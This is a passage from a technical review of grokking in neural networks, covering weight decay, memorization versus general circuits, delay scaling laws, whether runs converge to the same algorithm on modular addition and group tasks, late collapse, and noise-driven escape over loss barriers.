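The classification loss keeps falling as the logit (the network's raw score) for the correct answer grows, so it pushes both circuits to become stronger. Weight decay counters this by shrinking weights in proportion to their size. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm, and training can lower the total penalty by shifting weight to the more efficient circuit.

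The researchers tested this explanation in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, where training controlled only how strongly each table contributed. The memorizing table needed twice the norm to produce the same output, so its squared norm, which weight decay penalizes, was four times as large. The general table started more slowly, began to grow noticeably by about step 2,500, and then took over. When the general table was the one that needed more norm, it never took over. When both tables learned equally fast, the delay disappeared. For an early solution to last a long time before it is replaced, it therefore has to be learned faster than the later one but need more norm for the same output.

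Memorization requires larger weights with every added example, while the weights needed for a general rule stay the same size. Varma and colleagues confirmed this on modular addition by training some networks on random labels, which they could only memorize, and others on enough data that nearly all of the output came from the rule. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which memorization and the rule need equally large weights, and below it weight decay should favor memorization.

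This led them to predict "ungrokking". They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113 until the networks answered every pair correctly, and then continued training on a small subset. If the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100 percent, even though no example in the subset contradicted the rule. As predicted, the final accuracy did not depend on the strength of weight decay, which affects how fast the weights change but not which circuit is more efficient. Longer training made the network worse, as it did in the misgrokking that Lyu and colleagues constructed.

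The replacement can also stall. Among 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, and many others stayed at that level for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. One run on 1,532 pairs reached about 55 percent test accuracy at epoch 8 million, remained there for 10 million epochs, and then rose to 100 percent.

An appendix to the same study shows that the critical dataset size depends on where training starts. Networks starting from random weights reached about 70 percent test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that had already grokked on the full table still had about 70 percent when they continued training on only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an oversimplified concept. On small datasets, the networks that had already grokked also always ended with a lower training loss than those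 that started from random weights. The history of the run affected the outcome even though weight decay was on in both cases. The difference may not be permanent, because Varma and colleagues guess that many of their unfinished runs from random weights would have generalized fully with more time.

### The weight-norm account

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explained the delay by the overall size of the weights. At a large norm, many settings fit the training data but do badly on new data. Good solutions lie near some smaller norm $w_c$. A network that starts at a larger norm $w_0$ quickly finds a nearby setting that fits, and weight decay then shrinks the weights as exp(−λ*t*). The wait is

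$$t \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}$$

They tested this with a small network that learned to imitate another network of the same design. When its starting weights were twice the usual size, the time to fit the training data did not depend on λ, but the time to generalize was proportional to 1/λ. When the starting weights were half the usual size, the network generalized quickly with any λ.

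The same method produced grokking on ordinary data. An image classifier with enlarged starting weights, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits instead of 60,000, fitted its examples long before it did well on new ones. A network that judged film reviews fitted 1,000 of them within about 100 steps but began to improve on others only around step 1,000. Liu and colleagues found no such delay with starting weights of the usual size. A long delay is therefore typical of arithmetic tables and of setups designed to produce it.

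*Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents all three explanations as viable in November 2026. They mostly address different questions: what forms during the plateau, why it replaces the early solution, and how long that takes. However, experiments from 2026 have changed the role of the weight norm in these explanations.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found that networks learning modular addition grokked at almost the same weight norm whatever the learning rate or amount of data. When the researchers held the norm fixed throughout training by rescaling the weights after every step, the networks grokked at every value they tried, though a norm 10 percent higher roughly doubled the time this took. The shared norm is therefore the one that unconstrained networks happen to have reached by the time they generalize, not a threshold they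 must reach. The result does not carry over well to networks with layer normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, because there the total weight norm no longer determines the scale of the output.

In some tasks the norm hardly changes. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to tell whether two numbers are both odd or both even. Across 30 runs, the norm stayed within about 4 percent of its starting value throughout the plateau. As in the four-point example of Xu, Lin and colleagues, later training can still replace the early solution even when the norm is steady.

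### How the wait depends on the settings

According to the theory for small weight decay, the wait should grow as 1/λ. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured it across 384 combinations of settings, using networks with two hidden layers on modular addition and division. Of the 356 runs that did not break down, 297 grokked within 150,000 steps. For these, the best fit was

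$$T \propto H^{-0.27}\, D^{-2.04}\, \eta^{-0.50}\, \lambda^{-0.64}$$

where *T* is the step at which test accuracy passes 95 percent, *H* is the width of the network, and *D* is the fraction of the table used for training. The fit explains 73 percent of the variation in log *T* (R² = 0.73).

Halving λ multiplies the wait by 2^0.64, or about 1.6, whereas the theory predicts a factor of 2. The gap widens for larger changes in λ. If λ falls a hundredfold, the fitted formula predicts a wait 19 times as long, and the theory predicts one 100 times as long. Halving the data multiplies the wait by about 4.

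Two things suggest that 0.64 is too low. First, the fit leaves out the 59 runs that never grokked, many of which had weak weight decay. At λ = 0.1, fewer than 60 percent of runs grokked in time. Dropping the slowest runs makes λ seem to matter less than it does. Second, the formula counts steps from the start of training, which includes time spent memorizing that the theory does not cover.

In an earlier experiment, the measured effect of λ depends heavily on whether the time spent memorizing is counted. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) cut λ from 1 to 0.1 in a one-layer Transformer. Counted from the start, the time to generalize rose sixfold, from 2,100 to 12,700 steps. But at λ = 1 the network spent about half of its 2,100 steps memorizing. Their figures imply that the delay after memorization rose from about 1,000 steps to about 12,000,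 slightly more than the tenfold rise that 1/λ would give. In a follow-up from May, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured an exponent of 1.26 ± 0.21 for λ, compatible with 1. They also fitted a version of the 1/(ηλ) law on a single setting and predicted the delays of 26 other runs with an average error of 18 percent.

Such formulas can be far off outside the range of values used to fit them. In the March experiments by Truong and colleagues, cutting the learning rate by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001, made generalization take about 120 times as long. Kataria's exponent, fitted on learning rates between 0.001 and 0.03, would give a factor of 4.5.

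The data exponent has a similar problem. Under Kataria's formula, going from 30 to 29 percent of the table should lengthen the wait by about 7 percent, but near that point Power and colleagues saw increases of 40 to 50 percent for each percent of data removed. They used a different task and network, so the numbers need not match exactly. Still, the wait probably grows much faster than a power law predicts close to the smallest dataset that works.

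A grokking delay that scales as 1/(ηλ) reveals little about what is happening inside the network. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) derives an exact law of this kind for linear models and reports that delays in modular addition follow the predicted scaling. But *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points out that models that cannot change their internal features have the same scaling as networks that learn new ones. The scaling is good evidence that weight decay determines the length of the delay, but showing that one algorithm has replaced another requires internal analysis like that of Nanda and colleagues.

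The random start can matter as much as any setting. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a two-layer network on 20 percent of an addition table from five random starts. Three runs had delays of 20,000 to 32,000 steps, one took 210,000, and one had not grokked after 400,000. Kataria repeated ten configurations with five starts each and found a typical variation of only 8 percent. The larger spread in Manir and Rupa's runs may come from their small training set, which puts the networks closer to the point where they fail to generalize at all.

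A network that has not grokked by the end of a training run may still grok with more steps. Truong and colleagues report in the March study that no network grokked within 15,000 steps at λ = 0.01, and conclude that regularization was too weak. But their networks needed about 12,000 steps after memorizing to grok at λ = 0.1, so the 1/λ law predicts around 120,000 at λ = 0.01, and the runs were far too short to test that conclusion. Kataria similarly conjectures that the memorized solution is stable below λ ≈ 1, although many of the runs below that value did grok.

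### Whether weight decay is necessary

Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or another regularizer. The May study by Truong and colleagues tested this by either switching off weight decay or freezing the weight norm once a network had memorized its examples. None of the six altered runs grokked, while all three unaltered runs did. But the norm at memorization was about five times its final value, and the June result showed that a higher norm lengthens the wait. The six altered runs might therefore have grokked if the experiment had run much longer.

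There is also good evidence that grokking can occur without weight decay, beginning with the original division run. Liu and colleagues saw delayed generalization without it in a network that predicted a property of molecules. The June study by Truong and colleagues cites work by Golechha, who observed grokking without weight decay on images and film reviews while the weight norm was growing. The modular-addition network of Lyu and colleagues also grokked without it, though less abruptly.

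Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, give a model in which they can prove that weight decay is unnecessary. The task is to predict a label of +1 or −1. One input feature always carries the right answer, but its size ε is very small. Several hundred other features are random. The model soon uses chance correlations in the random features to classify most training examples correctly, and these correlations do not help on new data. Let θ be the contribution of the true feature to the output, where θ = 1 is ideal. After the random features have settled, and without weight decay, it grows approximately as

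$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 2\varepsilon q\,\theta(1-\theta)$$

where *q* is the share of the labels' variation that the random features cannot fit. With 400 examples and 360 random features, *q* is about 0.1. The true feature wins in the end, but slowly, because both ε and *q* are small. Adding weight decay can make things worse. With ε = 0.01, a λ of only 0.001 was enough to keep the model from ever reaching 95 percent test accuracy.

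In this model, the training accuracy is high early on, but the training loss is not yet zero, and the remaining error strengthens the true feature. If there are more random features than examples, *q* is zero and the true feature stops growing. The proof doesn't conflict with the earlier result that a regression model with zero loss and no regularizer stops changing, because "fitted" here means high training accuracy, not zero loss.

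Varma and colleagues admit that their account does not fully explain grokking without weight decay. They suggest that other effects of gradient descent also favor efficient circuits, and that the speed of the change depends on the combined strength of these effects and weight decay. This would explain why grokking usually becomes slower, but does not always vanish, as λ goes to zero. The evidence suggests that weight decay is the most dependable driver of the change, but not the only one. Too much weight decay can also hinder grokking. In the March experiments, only 3 of 10 networks grokked at λ = 2, and none did at λ = 5.

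### What becomes of the early solution

In the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, the early solution had no practical influence by the end of training. Deleting everything from the output except the five frequencies cut the test loss by 70 percent, so some other computation remained and was slightly harmful. But the loss was already so small (about 0.0000002) that this computation affected no answers. Early training had produced a solution with perfect training accuracy, and later training on the same examples replaced it.

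The early solution in these experiments is easy to displace, however. It needs much larger weights than the general rule, and it appears only because it is quicker to learn. When the two solutions needed weights of similar size, Varma and colleagues saw mixtures of the two and plateaus of 10 million epochs. If two early solutions lead to rules that need equally large weights, weight decay doesn't favor either rule, and grokking is no evidence that longer training would make the runs agree.

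Lin and Wang tested how long a brief change to training can affect the result. They saved a network's full state at many points on the plateau, restarted from each with weight decay raised or lowered for a short time, and then restored the normal value. They trained 239,260 of these branches across three tasks. In one run on the odd-or-even task, the network fitted its examples at epoch 375 and generalized at around epoch 9,600. When the change came after about epoch 5,500, more weight decay consistently brought generalization forward, and less delayed it.

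Short changes to weight decay before about epoch 5,000 affected timing in no stable order. They also tended to send the network to a different solution. Lin and Wang compared each altered network with the original by moving in a straight line between their weights, taking each network when it first reached 95 percent test accuracy. Test loss rose steeply along the way, but this barrier almost disappeared for later changes. Equal test accuracy does not show whether the separated networks follow different rules, and Lin and Wang compared them soon after they generalized, not after long further training. Still, the short change to weight decay affected which solution the networks reached thousands of epochs later, even though all of the altered networks had stopped relying on memorization.

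## Whether networks that grok reach the same solution

Late training can replace an early solution without leading every run to the same new one. Lin and Wang's experiment gave some evidence of this, since briefly changing weight decay often left a network separated from the original by a barrier, even though both generalized. Whether the difference between such networks matters depends on what they compute, which researchers have examined most closely for modular addition.

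### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small Transformers on addition modulo 59 and argued that the networks had learned two different algorithms. Both algorithms place the numbers around several circles, as on a clock face. On a circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/59.

The Clock algorithm is the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues had found, in which the network adds the two angles. It stores the coordinates of each point, cos *wa* and sin *wa*, and not the angle itself, so it has to use identities such as

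$$\cos(wa + wb) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

This requires multiplying one input by the other. Attention, the part of a Transformer that combines information from different positions, can do the multiplication.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, which is half their sum. The numbers 8 and 10 also add up to 6 on a clock, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, toward 9. All pairs with the sum 6 have midpoints on this one line through the center, and the lines for the different sums divide the disc into slices. To find the right slice, the network doubles the angle of the midpoint, which makes opposite directions count as the same. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily. The score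 for each possible answer *c* is then

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The first factor, which is missing from the Clock's score, is the midpoint's distance from the center. When two numbers lie opposite each other, this distance is zero and the midpoint doesn't identify their sum. On a clock face, 1 and 7 add up to 8 while 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both midpoints fall on the center. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but pairs that come close get weak scores. A network can compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, it answered 33 percent of the pairs correctly, and with three circles it answered 91 percent.

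Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the attention mechanism a network could use, from none (every position counts equally) to all of it, to see what determines which algorithm it learns. Networks mostly learned the Clock when attention was strong and the Pizza when it was weak, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Small changes to the starting weights can also lead to a different algorithm, they report, but the regular patterns they describe concern attention and width. Many networks fitted neither description: only 34 percent of the one-layer networks with perfect validation accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and in deeper networks the share was between 6 and 12 percent. The rest arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

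Two later studies dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In this account, the neurons of each frequency narrow the answer down to a set of similar candidates, and only the right answer belongs to all the sets. The number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention all followed this pattern. However, the paper presents the theorem as a template that networks can fill in differently, so the two circuits could still differ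 in detail.

The second reply, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), goes further and concludes that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined hundreds of networks, as well as two that Zhong and colleagues had published, one labelled a Clock and the other a Pizza. In both kinds, the first layer of neurons after attention arranged the inputs in the flat disc expected of a Pizza. The supposed Clock networks also responded most strongly when *a* and *b* were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a mark of the Pizza. One of the four designs tested, which receives the two numbers side by side rather than adding them, formed a torus instead. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the torus as part of the same family because flattening it gives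 the disc.

The replies give good reasons to think the two algorithms are more similar than they first seemed. The original measurements still showed a difference in the outputs, since the score for the correct answer depended strongly on *a* − *b* in the network without attention and much less in the other. Whether these are two algorithms or two versions of one depends partly on how much detail the description should include. The dispute matters less for trajectory effects, because attention strength is fixed for the whole run. If two networks differ because their designs differ, there is no reason to expect longer training to remove the difference.

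### What differs between runs of the same network

Runs with identical settings can still use different frequencies, and weight decay cannot be expected to remove this difference. Suppose one network adds modulo 59 using frequency 3. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero factor, modulo 59, reorders the numbers but preserves sums. Relabeling the network's inputs and outputs in this way gives another network that adds equally well and has exactly the same weight norm, but uses a different frequency. Weight decay therefore does not favor either network on the full addition table, although the pairs in the training set may slightly favor one.

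Early training may determine which solution a network reaches. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes grokking as weight decay pruning the frequencies that the final solution does not use. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), the wave patterns of the final algorithm were already present in networks that had not generalized. Some of these networks had trained on so many wrong labels that they answered only 0.4 percent of the examples correctly, yet an idealized model built from their wave patterns answered 95.8 percent correctly. On this account, grokking sharpens a structure that formed during memorization, so late training can remove the memorized answers and still preserve the effect of early training on the final solution.

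The number of neurons a network uses is easier to change. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer on addition modulo 31. With a standard training method, the network relied on the equivalent of about 154 neurons. When they altered the method so that every neuron received an equally large learning signal, it relied on about 254. Both networks used the same wave-based algorithm, and the number of neurons used varied little between random starts. When they switched a network that had already grokked with the standard method to the altered one, it was using more than 95 percent of its neurons within 300 epochs, and its test accuracy stayed above 98 percent. The new method overrode the earlier one's effect on how many neurons the network used, even though the network had already found a general solution.

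Such internal differences can affect how quickly a network learns a new task. The network that had concentrated its computation for addition in fewer neurons learned subtraction in 640 epochs, compared with 1,540 for the network that had spread it across more. Sager and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to the neurons that the faster network had barely used for addition.

Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, asked whether a network that groks ends up different from one that generalizes steadily. They kept the data, network and regularizer the same and changed only the size of the starting weights, since large ones cause grokking. In a task from physics, the networks classified 16-by-16 grids of magnetic spins, each pointing up or down, as being in an ordered or a disordered phase. Both the networks that grokked and those that generalized steadily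 learned to compute the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighboring spins point in opposite directions. On addition modulo 113, both kinds of network developed neurons that each followed mainly one frequency.

The encodings were not always equally efficient. In the addition task, networks that started with small weights and learned steadily could lose many more of their weights than networks that had grokked and still keep their accuracy. In the most extreme case, deleting 95 percent of the weights lowered accuracy by only 5 percent. Manning-Coe and colleagues put this at five times the compression reached in grokking, but that network also had ten times stronger weight decay and its wave patterns were breaking down, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how the network learned. The advantage of steady learning also disappeared when they increased the batch size from 64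 to 200, and the spin task showed no clear relation between starting weights and compression. *Same features, different encodings*, a conference talk by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton that covers a third task, recognizing handwritten digits, again reports shared features with encodings that can differ up to tenfold in efficiency. The size of the starting weights can thus affect how efficiently the finished network encodes its solution, but only under some settings.

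### When two rules fit the training data

Modular addition is a poor test of whether networks end with the same behavior, because the table has only one correct completion. In February 2025, researchers reported an experiment in which the training data allowed two. They used group operations, rules that combine two elements of a set into a third, as modular addition does. They chose pairs of groups that have the same number of elements and whose tables agree on at least half of their entries, then trained networks only on those shared entries. A network could complete the table according to either group and still fit every training example.

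The largest test used two groups of 24 elements, S₄ (the ways to reorder four objects) and A₄ × Z₂. Of 10,000 networks with different random starts, 6.5 percent learned the full table of S₄, 0.5 percent learned that of A₄ × Z₂, and the remaining 93 percent learned neither. In a smaller test with 100 networks and groups of 120 elements, about 4 percent learned the table for reordering five objects and about 6 percent learned the other group's table, too few to show a preference. With another pair of groups, networks learned only the one in which the order of the two elements being combined does not matter.

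The networks that learned S₄ tended to have a lower training loss and smaller weights than those that learned the other group. They also tended to have a lower local learning coefficient, which estimates a solution's complexity from how much the weights can change without raising the loss. All three differences fit the idea that training tends to produce simpler solutions, but the researchers measured them at the end of training, so they do not predict the outcome in advance. The values also overlapped a great deal, and many networks that learned neither table had a low loss and a low coefficient too. The researchers suspect that some of these had found other simple rules. They also looked for a property of the groups themselves that would predict which group a network would learn, but found none.

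To learn when a run's outcome becomes fixed, they made small random changes to the weights at different points in training and then continued training. Early changes could lead the network to a different solution, but the outcome became stable well before the network's answers on new inputs showed which rule it would follow. Around epoch 600, one run briefly moved toward the other group and was more sensitive to such changes, then returned to its original course.

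None of the runs that learned either of the 24-element groups switched late. Their answers did not change at all over the last 500 of 3,000 epochs. In a separate test with the larger groups, the researchers first taught networks one full table and then continued training only on the shared entries. About 7 or 8 percent of the networks partly lost the rule they had learned while still answering every shared entry correctly. A few of these later recovered it, but the researchers do not report any network that switched to the other rule. The remaining networks kept their first rule, though both rules fitted the new training data equally well.

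More training may even magnify small differences. The researchers calculated how the final weights respond to tiny changes in the starting weights. The result suggested that, if training continued forever, an arbitrarily small change could lead to a clearly different end point, though they warn that numerical errors could have produced this result. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity in a small network trained on modular arithmetic. Changing the order in which the computer added numbers, or the device it ran on, altered whether individual runs grokked but did not detectably change the average rate.

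Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) found more regular behavior in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, for which they trained 270 small Transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was correctly nested, or had neither property, so a network could succeed by counting the brackets or by checking the nesting. The two rules give different answers for the string ")(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but is not correctly nested. Every network classified at least 99 percent of new strings of the familiar kind correctly. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings for which the rules give different answers.

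The networks fell into three clusters. One counted brackets and another checked their nesting. The third accepted unfamiliar strings that began with an opening bracket, although these networks did well on familiar strings, where that rule would have failed. Li and colleagues think the rule was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. Other one-layer networks often passed through a similar stage before they settled on counting. The rule survived only in one-layer networks trained without weight decay. With weight decay, all one-layer networks counted, which is good evidence that a regularizer can remove an early solution's influence on unfamiliar inputs even when that solution has no visible influence on familiar ones.

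Weight decay did not lead all networks to the same solution, however. Each combination of settings had 15 runs, covering five random starts and three orders of the data, and both two- and three-layer networks could end with either counting or nesting. Stronger weight decay made the results cluster more tightly, but it favored nesting in two-layer networks and counting in three-layer ones. Which rule is simplest in terms of weight decay therefore depends on the network's design. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same Transformers, reports that LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, always learned nesting. How much history matters can thus vary with the type of network, even on the same task.

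In some networks, parts of the attention mechanism tracked how deeply each bracket was nested, and these networks usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. But disabling some of these parts made a network follow the rule more closely, so they were not always the reason a network followed it.

### Whether the grokked solution lasts

A network that has grokked can lose its general solution while it keeps training on the same data. Prakash and Martin call this anti-grokking in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), having first described it in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025). Their main network learned to recognize handwritten digits from 1,000 examples, with enlarged starting weights and no weight decay. Its test accuracy began to rise after about 100,000 steps and peaked at about a million. By 10 million steps it had fallen to about 50 percent,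 while training accuracy remained perfect. They describe this as a collapse to chance, but chance with ten digits would be 10 percent. A small Transformer trained on modular addition also collapsed.

This happened without any reduction in the training data, unlike the ungrokking that Varma and colleagues predicted. Late in training, the first layer of the digit network had developed patterns shaped like particular digits, and Prakash and Martin think the network had begun to memorize individual examples. It is less clear why the network's weights kept changing for so long without weight decay. The optimizer, AdamW, may be a cause, because it divides its steps by the recent size of the gradient and can therefore take large steps when the gradient is tiny.

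In the digit network, a weight decay of 0.01 almost prevented the collapse. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, found a less simple pattern on addition modulo 97. After 20,000 epochs, all five runs with weight decay λ = 0.1 still generalized, as did four of five at λ = 0.5, three of five at λ = 1 and four of five at λ = 2. In one run with λ = 1, test accuracy fell to 46 percent. With five runs per setting, the differences could easily be due to chance. Stronger weight decay also speeds up the whole process. In Verma's experiments, the time to grok fell from 1,090 epochs at λ = 0.1 to 83 at λ = 2, so 20,000 epochs is about 18 times the grokking time at λ = 0.1 and 240 times at λ = 2. The runs at λ = 0.1 may have kept their solution only because they had trained for much less time relative to their grokking time.

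It is also unclear whether the two studies observed the same process. Prakash and Martin treat an unusual distribution of the weights as a warning sign of collapse, but in the run that Verma analyzed, a similar change came when the network first grokked. Either way, Verma's networks with the same settings all generalized, and then some lost the solution while others kept it. Longer training created a difference between runs that had not been visible before.

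### The four senses of "erased"

Networks that grok usually reach nearly equal training loss, though not necessarily identical. In Manning-Coe and colleagues' small-batch addition runs, the size of the starting weights affected both the final loss and how far the network could be compressed.

Networks often end up behaving the same *on the training distribution*. With enough examples of modular addition and suitable weight decay, most runs end by answering the whole addition table correctly, regardless of what they memorized earlier. The main exceptions are runs that have not generalized when training stops and runs that later collapse. In both cases, the random initialization can determine which networks are affected.

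Off-distribution behavior gives the clearest evidence that replacing the early solution does not guarantee that every run ends with the same one. Networks trained on the same brackets or the same group entries followed different rules on inputs where the training data did not determine the answer. In the group experiment, the successful networks then kept their rules. These runs were short enough that networks might still switch rules much later.

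Whether networks learn the same *internal algorithm* depends on the level of detail. Networks that learn modular addition seem to share a family of wave-based solutions, at least when they arrange the numbers in circles. The frequencies they use can differ permanently, since weight decay gives little advantage to one set over another. The number of neurons used in the computation, by contrast, quickly adapted to a new training method, so a network can lose some traces of its earlier training while keeping others.

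## Barriers between solutions, and the time needed to cross them

The slow drift caused by weight decay and noise stays within the valley where a network first settled. If two runs settle in different valleys, at least one of them usually has to cross a region of higher loss, called a barrier, before they can end in the same place. Small steps computed from the full dataset lower the loss, so they will not take a run into that region. Steps computed from small batches sometimes raise the loss by chance, and enough of these uphill steps in a row can carry a network over the barrier.

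### The exponential law

A molecule in a chemical reaction is in a similar position. Heat jostles it, and now and then it collects enough energy to get from one state to another. The Arrhenius law gives the expected wait as

$$\tau \approx \tau_0\, e^{\Delta E/T}$$

where Δ*E* is the height of the barrier, *T* is the temperature, and τ₀ is the typical time between attempts. In a neural network, the loss takes the place of energy and training noise takes the place of temperature. The noise weakens as the batch size *B* grows, and a higher learning rate makes each random push larger, so the effective temperature is roughly proportional to η/*B*.

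Suppose the barrier is 10 times the noise level and the network makes one attempt per step. The expected wait is *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000 steps, which takes 22 seconds on a computer that runs 1,000 steps per second. Halving the learning rate or doubling the batch size doubles the ratio to 20, and the wait becomes 485 million steps, or nearly six days. Doubling the ratio again, to 40, makes the wait about 7.5 million years. By comparison, halving the learning rate twice makes forgetting through weight decay only four times slower. A crossing that is certain to happen eventually can therefore take longer than any practical training run.

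These waiting times are averages, and each crossing happens at random. If the chance of crossing stays constant over time, a run that lasts a tenth of the average wait has about a 10 percent chance of crossing. Among many runs of that length with the same setup, a few will have lost the early difference completely, while the rest will still have all of it.

Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, derived a version of the law for SGD:

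$$\tau = \frac{2\pi}{|h_b|}\exp\!\left[\frac{2B\,\Delta L}{\eta}\left(\frac{s}{h_a}+\frac{1-s}{|h_b|}\right)\right]$$

Here τ is the number of steps multiplied by η, and Δ*L* is the height of the barrier. The curvature of the loss along the escape route is *h*ₐ at the bottom of the valley and *h*_b at the top of the pass, and *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the route. Batch noise is stronger where the loss curves more, so networks escape sharp valleys sooner and tend to end up in flat ones.

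The derivation assumes that the noise is weak and that the network settles into a valley long before leaving it. Xie and colleagues tested the formula on a mathematical test function and on very small networks, most of them two layers deep and ten neurons wide. They measured 100 escapes per setting. As predicted, the logarithm of the escape time grew in proportion to the batch size and to 1/η, for escapes that took between 50 and 100,000 steps.

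According to the theory, when networks can cross between valleys in both directions, the share of time they spend in each valley over the long run is proportional to the wait before leaving it. If the waits are 9 million and 1 million steps, a run will eventually spend 90 percent of its time in the first valley and 10 percent in the second, wherever it began. Very long training makes the odds of being in each valley independent of the starting point, but two runs can still end in different valleys.

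### A network trapped in a worse solution

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, deliberately trapped networks to measure such waits. Their linear network had three layers and 170 parameters. Each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, so the whole network does too. The data contained two features, or independent linear relations between input and output, with strengths 0.9 and 0.8. The network's rank is the number of features it has learned. At rank 2 it has learned both, at rank 1 only the stronger one, and at rank 0 it always outputs zero.

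Weight decay creates the trap. As a simplification, suppose each of the three layers multiplies a feature by the same factor *u*, so that the network gives the feature a strength of *u*³. If its strength in the data is *c*, the data pull *u* upward in proportion to *u*²(*c* − *u*³), while weight decay pulls it down in proportion to λ*u*. The feature grows only if

$$u\,(c-u^3) > \lambda$$

With *c* = 0.8 and λ = 0.32, this holds for *u* between about 0.45 and 0.70. A feature that starts below 0.45 shrinks to zero, and one that starts above it settles near 0.70. In a two-layer network, the pull of the data near zero is proportional to *u* rather than *u*². It can therefore outweigh the decay however small the feature is, so small features don't get trapped at zero.

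With weight decay λ = 0.32, a learning rate of 0.08 and batches of 64, networks with random starting weights reached rank 2 in about 10 epochs. Ersoy and Wiesner then prepared other networks with stronger weight decay, which removed one or both features, and returned λ to 0.32 so that the data and settings were the same in all three cases. A network that started at rank 1 stayed there for about 5,500 epochs before it jumped to rank 2. One that started at rank 0 needed more than 7,000 epochs to reach rank 1 and over 10,000 in total to reach rank 2. An epoch was eight steps, so reaching rank 2 took about 80 steps from random weights, about 44,000 from rank 1 and more than 80,000 from rank 0.

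To test the exponential law, Ersoy and Wiesner repeated the escape from rank 1 at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, with 50 runs at each. The logarithm of the average wait was nearly linear in *B*/η, with R² = 0.991. This is fairly good evidence for the law, but less decisive than it looks, because a wait that grew as 1/η, with no barrier, would give an R² of 0.91 on the same five points. The batch size was 64 throughout, so the experiment does not test its effect.

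The height of the barrier is much less certain. One figure caption gives λ as 0.03, but this is probably a misprint, since the text and appendix consistently give 0.32. Under the paper's formulas, however, learning the weaker feature lowers the total loss, including the decay penalty, only when λ is below about 0.295. At 0.32, rank 1 should therefore have the lower total loss, and the return from rank 2 to rank 1 should face the lower barrier. Ersoy and Wiesner instead describe rank 2, which has the lower test error, as the best solution at this setting.

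The paper reports a barrier of about 0.003 along the easiest route, whereas the slope of the line implies 0.15 ± 0.05. Evaluating the paper's formula at the stated settings gives about 0.028, which removes much of the gap. The paper attributes the gap to the shape of the landscape in the network's many other dimensions, but its proposed correction does not depend on the noise level, so it would shift the line up without making it steeper.

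In a further experiment, Ersoy and Wiesner reproduced the usual grokking curve with only 25 training examples and λ = 0.0025. Test error stayed on a plateau for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply. The batch size was 64, so each step presumably used all 25 examples, unless batches contained repeats. If every step did use them all, there was no batch noise to carry the network over a barrier, and something else must have ended the plateau. The title's claim to explain grokking is too strong for this evidence, and Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that the word may cover several different mechanisms.

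### Jumps that go only one way

In similar networks, noise can also remove features, sometimes irreversibly. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, study linear networks with at least three layers that fill in the missing entries of a matrix. They prove that, if the L2 regularization and learning rate are small enough, SGD always has some chance of jumping from a higher-rank solution to a lower-rank one, but no chance of jumping back.

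Each training step uses one known entry, drawn at random. If every draw comes from the same few columns for long enough, weight decay shrinks the weights behind the other columns almost to zero, because no data counteract it. Once a feature is small enough, weight decay is stronger than the pull of any single entry, so no later sequence of draws can restore the feature.

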